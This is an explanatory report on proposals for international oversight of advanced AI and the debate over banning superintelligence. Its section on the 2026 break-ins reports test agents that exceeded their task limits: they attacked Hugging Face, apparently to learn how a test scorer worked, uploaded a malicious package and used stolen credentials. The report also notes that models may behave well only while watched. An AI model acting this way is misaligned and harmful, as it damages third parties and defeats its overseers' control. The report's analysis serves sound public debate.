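# Proposals for an international body to oversee advanced AI, and the dispute over whether to build AGI at all

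## Advanced AI and what an international body could do about it

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and so far each government has decided for itself what the companies on its territory may do. Governments, companies and campaigners have proposed giving part of that authority to an international body, which several states would set up by treaty or a looser agreement. The body could study the most capable AI systems, write safety rules for them, inspect their developers, build such systems itself or forbid them. As of December 2026, no international body has the power to inspect an AI developer or halt its work. The proposals differ widely, partly because their supporters disagree about whether anyone should build AI that matches or surpasses human thought.

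### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. A single system would qualify if it could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and learn an unfamiliar trade about as well as a capable employee. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can do only one task. Definitions differ and no law contains an agreed one, so experts can disagree over whether a particular system is AGI.

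Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Such a system would, for example, do better physics than any physicist and plan a military campaign better than any general. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, Bello (2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's shorter definition, "smarter than humans across the board", and argues that present systems have not yet reached that level.

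A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Claude Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic, was one in the summer of 2026. The models in this category change as more capable ones appear, so a rule for frontier models applies to some developers today, whereas a rule for superintelligence would not apply until AI reached a level of ability that may be years off or close.

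In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. For example, a model might write the code and run the experiments for the next model, which then does that work faster for the one after it. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of such a process if nothing constrained it. The process could also begin where no outsider sees it, because systems that automate AI research are first used inside companies, as Bengio and co-authors pointed out in September 2026.

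Compute is the computing work used to train and run AI, or the chips that do it. Engineers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to do that many, while ten thousand such chips at full speed would take less than twelve days. Rule-makers like compute thresholds because operations are easier to count than abilities are to measure. But compute is still a proxy, as Bello objects, since it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do.

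### Why a treaty needs a settled word

If states agree to ban superintelligence, or to admit inspectors once a company comes near it, they also have to agree on which systems the word covers. The United States has made this harder. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as replacing the older term.

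The order does not tie the new name to any level of ability. It uses the US Code's existing definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that can pursue objectives set by people and make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, stresses that existing statutes, regulations and contracts are unchanged, so for now the order changes the terminology but not the reach of federal law. That may change, because the order also asks the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a legal definition of the new term. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the order gave him 60 days. That period ended on 28 November.

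Bello argues that a name that already covers all AI cannot also mark the threshold at which stricter oversight of the most capable systems begins. In Washington's official vocabulary, a clause against "developing superintelligence" would ban even spam filters, although ordinary technical usage reserves the word for something nobody has yet built. Washington has been urging its partners to adopt the new term, and on 17 October the chair of the International Monetary Fund's steering committee issued a statement that used "advanced intelligence technologies" instead of "artificial intelligence". Within the United States, California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using the old name, and Giella found both names on a single State Department web page.

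Negotiators could easily get round the American usage, since treaties usually define their own terms, but choosing a definition would be harder. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines "artificial superintelligence" to cover systems with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", along with systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The word "match" lowers the threshold to roughly the level of AGI, and a system could meet it without matching humans at every task. A court might well find that the definition covers models already on sale. The bill's other test is whether a system is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. That is closer to what the bill's supporters fear, but no laboratory could test it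 in full.

Even with an agreed definition, an international body would need a way to detect when a system meets it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives them software tasks and records how long each task would take a human expert. A model's score is the length of task it completes at least half the time. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours and warned that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, and may behave differently in the two. A treaty could therefore set a threshold higher than anyone can measure.

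### The break-ins of 2026

The matter became urgent in 2026 because AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, broke into real outside systems while their developers were testing them. In July, agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August, reported that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, some after noting that it lay outside their task. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. In September Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models had entered third parties' systems, also during cybersecurity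 tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, but after a fuller review it concluded that the models themselves had behaved badly, tending to discount evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly taking harmful actions in pursuit of the task. It found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

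It is debatable how much this supports international oversight. Both companies had relaxed their usual safeguards for the tests, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. On that view, the remedy is better engineering at a handful of firms. But the firms were slow to learn what their own systems had done. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its agents until 20 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In August, Anthropic discovered an incident from January. The news site The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies.

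The METR inquiry also gives some idea of how outside inspection works when it depends on the company's consent, which an inspectorate with legal powers would not need. OpenAI invited the investigators in, shared more than a thousand transcripts and paid them nothing, which protected their independence. It also set the dates they could examine, excluded the later compromise of its infrastructure and had the right to remove non-public information from what they published. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they regard the exercise as an excellent precedent.

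### Why national rules alone may fail

A dangerous model can cause harm in countries where its developer's regulator has no authority. In the most serious of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository that programmers everywhere use to install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Strictly regulating its own developers does not protect a country from models built abroad or models that anyone can download. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to soon reach abilities comparable to those of its July agents.

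Competition is a separate difficulty. A government that tightens its rules may delay its own country's AI development and lose it business, while much of the added safety goes to everyone else. It may also see AI as a source of national power. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as an emerging means of attack. A state that holds both views has reason to want others to hold back while it moves quickly. Companies are in much the same position, since each may gain by moving first and so has reason to spend less on safety.

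Rules that one party writes for itself are also easy for that party to loosen. In 2025 the US government revoked an order that had required developers to report models trained above a set amount of compute. China's final rules of 2023 exempted unreleased systems that the draft had covered. Anthropic had promised stronger precautions for any model that could "significantly help" certain groups to make and use chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 it acknowledged that a new model met that wording on a very literal reading, though in its view not the level of risk the wording was meant to capture, and in May it rewrote the threshold. These cases show that each party could change its rules without outside agreement. Bello, who collects the cases, does not show that competition caused any of them, and a rule may deserve rewriting when experience shows that it was badly worded.

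If nearly all frontier developers are in two countries, two good national laws might achieve most of what an international body would. But each country would still want some assurance that the other was applying its law, and neither is likely to take the other's word for it.

### What a body could do

The proposals draw on six functions, all of which some international institution already performs in another field.

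| Function | What it would mean for advanced AI | Existing institution |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Review the evidence on what AI systems can do and what risks they carry | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews climate research for governments |
| Set standards | Write common safety rules and thresholds | The International Civil Aviation Organization adopts standards for air safety |
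| Inspect | Check that states and companies keep to what they agreed | The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites |
| Enforce | Impose penalties on those who break the rules | The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions |
| Develop jointly | Build advanced AI in a laboratory that several states own and run | CERN, the European physics laboratory, pools its members' money and scientists |
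| Share benefits | Give countries without AI industries access to the technology or its gains | Gavi, the vaccine alliance, helps poorer countries to obtain vaccines |

A body could take on one of these functions without the rest, and some would require much more of states than others. Assessment would require the least, and it is clearly needed. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by becoming able to copy themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. Governments have no shared body to resolve such contradictory findings. Standards would require more, because each party to a shared threshold would give up the freedom to change its own. Europe's code of practice is only a partial step towards shared standards, since it asks companies to define tiers of risk by what their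 models can do but lets each company set its own tiers.

Inspectors would need access to places that states and companies guard closely. The most capable models are often ones that a developer uses internally and has not released, so inspectors who saw only public products would miss the most important systems. Existing institutions are least reassuring on enforcement. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States and China, can veto sanctions. A body that relied on the Council could punish a small country's laboratory but would probably be powerless against those two states, which have the leading developers. Joint development and the sharing of benefits instead encourage states to join by giving them something in return for the freedom they give up.

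### Three positions on building AGI

The functions a government or campaigner wants depend largely on their view of building AGI. Some think developers should build it quickly, for its benefits and so that a rival does not build it first. Others want it built only under safety conditions, such as outside testing and evidence that people can keep control of the system. Still others think nobody should build it, either ever or until stated conditions are met.

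People who want to move fast tend to see an international regulator as an obstacle. According to Wiley Rein, Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that governments should avoid new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. The conditional position leads more naturally to standards and inspection, and often to pacing, which means deliberately slowing development so safety work and oversight can keep up. After the break-ins, Anthropic said it supported coordinated, verifiable pacing, and OpenAI accepted that it might have to pace its models' capabilities when its safeguards lag behind.

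Opponents of building such systems need a body that can enforce a legal ban on developing them. Their proposals often combine a permanent ban with a conditional one. The bill from Sanders and Casar, for example, would outlaw superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the ban. It would pause other advanced AI development only until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world.

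## The call to prohibit superintelligence and the arguments over building it at all

People had been signing the call for a ban for almost a year before Sanders and Casar wrote it into a bill. The call took its present form in the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports lifting the ban. The preamble describes the target as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", so a ban with that wording would leave AGI legal.

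The best-known signatories come from groups that rarely sign anything together. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry. The release also defines superintelligence more loosely than the statement does, requiring only that it outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks.

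Most of the signatures came early. Soon after the launch, Zvi Mowshowitz put the count at 32,214 in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, on the blog thezvi, and a Center for AI Safety newsletter soon reported more than 50,000. In July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute had called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Mowshowitz, who signed the new statement, reads it as much narrower than that letter. As he understands it, developers could carry on with ordinary AI and would have to stop only work with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence. Anyone who believes superintelligence is decades away should expect such a rule to restrict almost nothing for years. But if AI systems can quickly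 build better ones, a ban that applies only at the last step may come too late. The institute has since turned to an earlier step, and in November 2026 it published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

### What the poll measured

The institute supported the statement with a poll, which it summarised in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The pollster, Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It asked about "expert-level" AI, which is close to AGI, and "superhuman" AI, which is close to superintelligence.

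| View of how developers should proceed | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never build it | 17% | 30% |
| Build it only after showing that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Answers the pollster classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Build it through normal business processes, or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |

The campaign's headline figure, 64% against building superhuman AI under present conditions, is the sum of the first two rows of the last column. Those two groups disagree about the goal, since one would accept superintelligence once it was safe. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the press release that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have calculated this by subtracting the 5% who want development "as quickly as possible". The remaining 95% include people content to leave the matter to normal business and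 people with no settled view.

Before answering, respondents had also read that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warn of extreme risks while proponents expect enormous benefits. This is a fair summary of the debate, but the pollster found that only about half of Americans had thought with any frequency about AI's long-term effects, so some of the answers probably reflect the briefing. Still, the answers seem to reflect more than alarm. While 66% thought possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI. Opposition was also stronger among respondents who knew more about what AI can already do, with 72% of the best informed rejecting superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of the least informed.

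A later survey, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found in June 2026 that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, though it did not test support for a ban.

### From petition to legislation

According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He and Casar announced their plan on 3 September 2026. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cited that summer's break-ins, along with promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or pause if their systems outgrew their safeguards. The bill followed on 23 September.

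The bill is stricter than the statement in two ways. It would ban superintelligence permanently, with no conditions for lifting the ban, and it would also prohibit systems well short of superintelligence if they have what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Bryson Gillette had listed deceiving humans among the things AI can already do. Like the bill's main definition, the clause could therefore cover existing products, which is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI.

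Developers of other advanced systems would submit their plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work, and would need its approval again before release. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Sanders and Casar propose that companies that break the rules face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means the state dissolves the firm.

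Several employees of the leading companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes one of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Others who share the worry did not endorse the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, for example, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It has not become law, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

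Outside the United States the main lobbyist for a ban is ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs. On its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, the group claims the support of more than 125 lawmakers in Britain and more than 30 in Canada, and says it has briefed over 400 in four countries. The British supporters include a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose. These numbers are a better measure of concern than of support for a prohibition. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) describes the lawmakers as calling for binding limits "up to a ban", which could include people who would stop short of one.

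In that essay, published in June in the online magazine *Persuasion*, Miotti proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then form a group of countries that do the same. The group would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter anyone outside it. He thinks it could spot violations because advanced AI depends on a few suppliers of chips and on data centres that use as much power as small cities, but he expects this to become harder as algorithms and chips improve. He repeated the demand in *Time* in September with *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments not to wait for another warning shot.

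### Two disputes in one

People who signed the statement want different things. The actor Stephen Fry sees no need for superintelligence at all, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating it immoral, unnecessary and dangerous. But Bengio wants to advance safely toward superintelligence and asks for research into systems that are incapable of harming people. Stuart Russell, another leading computer scientist, describes the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense".

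One dispute is about whether a world with AGI or superintelligence would be worth having even if the machines did what people wanted. The other is about whether anyone can reach that world without disaster. A breakthrough in safety research might completely satisfy Bengio and Russell, but it would answer only part of Moore's objection.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, among the strictest prohibitionists, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want a global ban that extends even to research on better algorithms. Yet they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, as Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Their disagreement with the companies is about safety and timing rather than the goal itself. Delay would not resolve the objection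 of someone who expects AI to make human work and judgement pointless.

### The case against building

The argument from control begins with the fact that engineers train these systems on enormous quantities of data and then test what has emerged, rather than writing them line by line like ordinary software. Miotti reports an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside a model. Developers cannot observe a system's aims directly, so they have to infer them from its behaviour, and a system much cleverer than its testers could behave well for as long as it expected them to be watching. One laboratory's solution would not be enough either, because without regulation a rival could go ahead without using it. The July break-ins give this argument some support, since OpenAI lost track of agents far less capable than a superintelligence,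 but they do not prove that no method of control exists.

One good answer is that researchers may be unable to solve the problem in advance. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system at the level of AGI, because they can then study that system under constraints and use it to help with the research. The policy writer Dean Ball raises a related difficulty for the statement, which is that he does not see how research to show that development is safe could continue if the law forbids development until safety has been shown. A ban could exempt such research, but the exempt laboratory would then do much of what the ban forbids others to do. On the other side, an experiment on a dangerous system is safe only if the laboratory can contain the system, and in 2026 several laboratories could not.

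Even if the control problem were solved, a superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owner would raise the worry that its owner could gain too much power. Rulers and employers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse it. An owner with machines that did all this work better would no longer need their cooperation. In the institute's poll, 65% rated the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology as a good reason not to build superhuman AI.

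Defenders of AGI can reply that this depends on who owns the systems and under what law, as it does with other sources of wealth, and that a democracy that abstains may leave AGI to a dictatorship. President Trump made the second point crudely at the United Nations in September when he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The reply has force against one country stopping alone but less against a joint ban, and it leaves open how citizens would keep power over their own government once it no longer needed them.

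Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, raises the simpler objection that developers never asked for humanity's consent to what they are building. One of Mowshowitz's readers replied that no technology, from fire to the printing press, would have passed such a test. That is true, but a person who distrusted the printing press could decline to read, while nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction. A better reply is that people may not have consented to delay either. A patient who dies of a disease that AI might have cured would have had no say in a moratorium.

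### The case for building, and the danger of a ban

A central argument for building superintelligence is that going without it is also dangerous. Opponents compare building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to a risky operation for a heart patient, for whom refusing surgery is also dangerous, though less immediately. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. A superintelligence that worked as intended might cure those conditions, restore old people to youthful health and help humanity avoid wars and engineered plagues. Economic growth is another attraction, especially for people who are now poor.

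Ball's main argument is that stopping every country from building superintelligence would require a "global organization with essentially unchecked power", which he considers worse than the risk it would remove. Sriram Krishnan, then advising the White House on AI, endorsed his criticism. The argument deserves serious attention from anyone who fears that superintelligence would concentrate power, because a body able to search every large data centre and halt any project would concentrate power too.

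Mowshowitz collected the answers. The blogger Scott Alexander defended general statements of intent, arguing that people can agree on a value first and work out a policy later. Tegmark observed that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to carry out. Another critic pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without any world authority. This last answer seems the best, because each state could enforce the rule on its own territory. Miotti's plan works this way, but it relies on the countries that control the chip supply to punish those that do not enforce the rule. A government outside that group may find this hardly more acceptable than a world authority.

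In the same exchange, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. The clause "until proven safe" troubled him. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement, because he had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

### Bostrom's break-even risk

Bostrom tries to put numbers on the patient's choice. He considers only people alive today and asks what would give them the longest expected life. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which works out at a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everybody. Launching now then beats never launching if

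(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The more general formula is *x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀). Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure the quality of life before and after. The result depends heavily on what one puts in:

| Assumption about life after a successful launch | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
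| 1,400 years, no better than now | 97% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good | 99% |
| 60 years, no better than now | 33% |
| 60 years, twice as good | 67% |
| 1,400 years, no better than now, with each future year discounted by 3% | 44% |

The last row applies discounting, because many people care less about a benefit the further off it is. A 3% discount rate, which Bostrom treats as medium, shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 years and the 40 years to about 18. The famous 97% therefore depends on valuing a year in the thirty-first century as highly as next year. It also depends on risk neutrality, though Bostrom himself observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once.

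The launch could also be delayed. If safety research makes it less dangerous over time, the benefit of waiting has to be weighed against the deaths that occur meanwhile. Suppose the launch carries a 20% risk that five years of work would cut to 10%. Launching now gives 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 expected years. With a yearly risk of death of one in 40, about 12% of people would die during the wait, so waiting gives about 0.88 × 0.9 × 1,400 years, plus nearly five years lived in the meantime. That comes to about 1,117, almost the same as launching now. If the same progress took two years, waiting would give 1,200 expected years.

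The model, however, overstates the losses from short waits. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, or 2.5%, whereas 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The rates differ because the model spreads deaths evenly over time, when most occur in old age. At the actual rate, fewer than 4% of people would die in five years, and the five-year wait in the example would be the better choice, at about 1,218 against 1,120. The simplification distorts the result less for delays of several decades.

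Even on his own figures, Bostrom often finds some delay worthwhile, usually less than ten years. He favours an early launch if safety progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to build AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, so that researchers can make rapid safety progress with access to the real system. This advice assumes that whoever builds AGI first has enough of a lead to pause, which a company with a competitor three months behind might not. Bostrom also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

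### If future generations count

The calculation changes most when it includes people who are not yet born. Extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a delay of a few decades would only postpone the benefits for them. The main reason not to wait is then the chance that some other catastrophe destroys humanity first. If that chance is, for illustration, one in a thousand a year and the launch risk is 20%, one more year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the launch risk by 0.08 percentage points. In Bostrom's model for existing people, it would have to lower the risk by about two points, some 25 times as much.

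McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, states that delay tends to reduce the total risk of extinction if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and to raise it if AI risk is comparatively low. The risk from engineered pathogens could therefore be a reason to hurry, particularly if superintelligence would protect against them. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, if future people count morally, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make survival more likely.

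He does not present *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as his final view. In a preface to the online edition, he explains that he left the analysis covering future generations to later work that "might never get done", and in the discussion of the paper he declined to argue that counting only existing people is correct. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

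In "The AI Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones models a planner who chooses how many years to run an AI that makes everyone richer through economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom notes that the planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops improving people's lives.

In a simple version with round numbers, AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth six times what a person now consumes in a year. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume that the benefits fade faster. Under one common assumption, even limitless wealth would make a year of life only a sixth more valuable than it is now, and the planner should stop after four and a half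 years, at a total risk of about 4%.

The tolerable risk is much higher when Jones assumes that AI also lengthens lives. The economic argument for AGI based on longer lives is therefore much stronger than the one based on growth. A rich society has little reason to risk its existence to become richer, but people who expect to die within a few decades may have reason to accept the risk for a cure.

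### Narrow and non-agentic AI

If the prospect of curing ageing is what justifies the risk of building superintelligence, the argument depends largely on whether a cure requires superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that effective treatments for ageing might come from less general AI, or from research without AI. He thinks it might make sense to delay AGI for 50 years if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years.

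Supporters of the statement want AI tools that solve particular problems in health, energy or education and remain under human control. Aguirre developed this idea in his essay "Keep the Future Human" (2025). He argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, wide generality and the autonomy to act without supervision in one system. A program that predicts how proteins fold is extremely capable but neither general nor autonomous, and society can have many such tools without building AGI. To prevent systems that combine all three properties, he proposes legal limits on compute and strict liability for developers.

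The "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues also proposed in 2025 would be general but not autonomous. It would form theories to explain its observations and use them to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Unlike today's agents, it would pursue no goals of its own in the world. Researchers could ask it which drug is likely to work, or use it to check an agent's proposed actions and block any whose probability of harm was too high.

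The proposal sensibly addresses the control problem by removing autonomy, since agents pursuing the goals of a test carried out the break-ins of 2026. Its weakness is that a tool is easy to turn back into an agent. Someone could write a program that repeatedly queries the system for the action that would best achieve some goal and then carries it out. Companies would have a strong incentive to do this, because customers pay for AI that does the job rather than advising on it. Even a tool without autonomy may help a terrorist design a pathogen. Narrow AI offers opponents of superintelligence a way to keep many of its benefits, but governments would still have to enforce a limit.

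Nobody knows how many of the benefits of advanced AI would still be achievable under a prohibition. Curing one disease may be a narrow task, but stopping ageing might require the broad understanding that makes a system general. In that case, the prohibitionists would be asking people alive today to give up a large benefit.

### Who should decide

The statement does not specify who would certify that its two conditions had been met. There is no agreed measure of scientific consensus, and strong support among Americans would be poor evidence of what Indians or Nigerians want. The Future of Life Institute reported that respondents to the poll most often chose international scientific organisations to determine the course of advanced AI, with national government agencies close behind. The companies developing it came fourth overall but first among the respondents who knew least about AI.

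Scientists are the right people to ask whether a system is safe, but they have no special authority on whether a safe one would be worth having, or on how much risk people alive today may take on behalf of future generations. People's interests also differ. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable, who have more to lose by hurrying.

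In September 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a global citizens' assembly in the magazine *Noema*. In such an assembly, ordinary people chosen by lot, like jurors, hear and question experts from opposing sides, deliberate for days or months and then vote on recommendations. For a subject like this, the method has a clear advantage over a poll whose respondents have only a few paragraphs to go on. A global assembly would also change who gets heard. Of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to the world's population, about 40 would come from the United States and about 170 each from India and China.

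For the same reason, Washington would be unlikely to accept the result as binding. The organisers would also strongly influence the result by choosing the experts and the question. "Should anyone build superintelligence?" might well get a different answer from "Should we give up a possible cure for ageing?" National assemblies have had the most effect where the state had agreed to act on their recommendations. Ireland's assembly recommended in 2017 that the country relax its constitutional ban on abortion, and the government held a referendum, which passed in 2018. A global assembly would have no government to act on its recommendations.

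## The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates as models

A government that agrees to limit a kind of AI will want to know whether its rivals are keeping to the limit. Most proposals for checking this borrow from arms control, especially from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is among those who have cited it as a model. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) examined how the agency and its chemical counterpart, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had performed in Iran, Syria and Russia. He concluded that inspectors give governments valuable information but that enforcement depends on the great powers. The Iranian case has become considerably worse since he wrote.

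### The Baruch Plan

The United States' first proposal for controlling nuclear technology went much further than inspection. The financier Bernard Baruch presented it to a new United Nations commission in June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), as reproduced by Atomic Archive, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could endanger world security. The authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Countries could do less dangerous work, such as operating research reactors, under its licence.

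International ownership would have made inspection easier. An inspector at a national enrichment plant has to work out what the owner intends to do with the uranium. Under Baruch's plan, any such plant that the Authority did not own would have been a violation, whatever its purpose.

Baruch also insisted on swift punishment and wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto on matters of atomic weapons. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving little time for debate.

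The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether disarmament or international control should come first. Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working, so it would have kept its monopoly while foreign officials surveyed Soviet uranium. Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a proposed treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow. The treaty would have disarmed the Americans before any inspectorate existed to check on the Soviets.

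In December 1946 the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not proceed without Soviet consent. Better terms might not have saved the plan. During the talks the Soviet Union was secretly building its own bomb with information from spies at Los Alamos, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

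A plan for AI could easily run into the same quarrel. If the United States proposed inspections while American companies kept the best models, China might see this as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. The United States would be giving up that lead on trust if it agreed to a Chinese request that the companies stop first.

### From declaration to the Security Council

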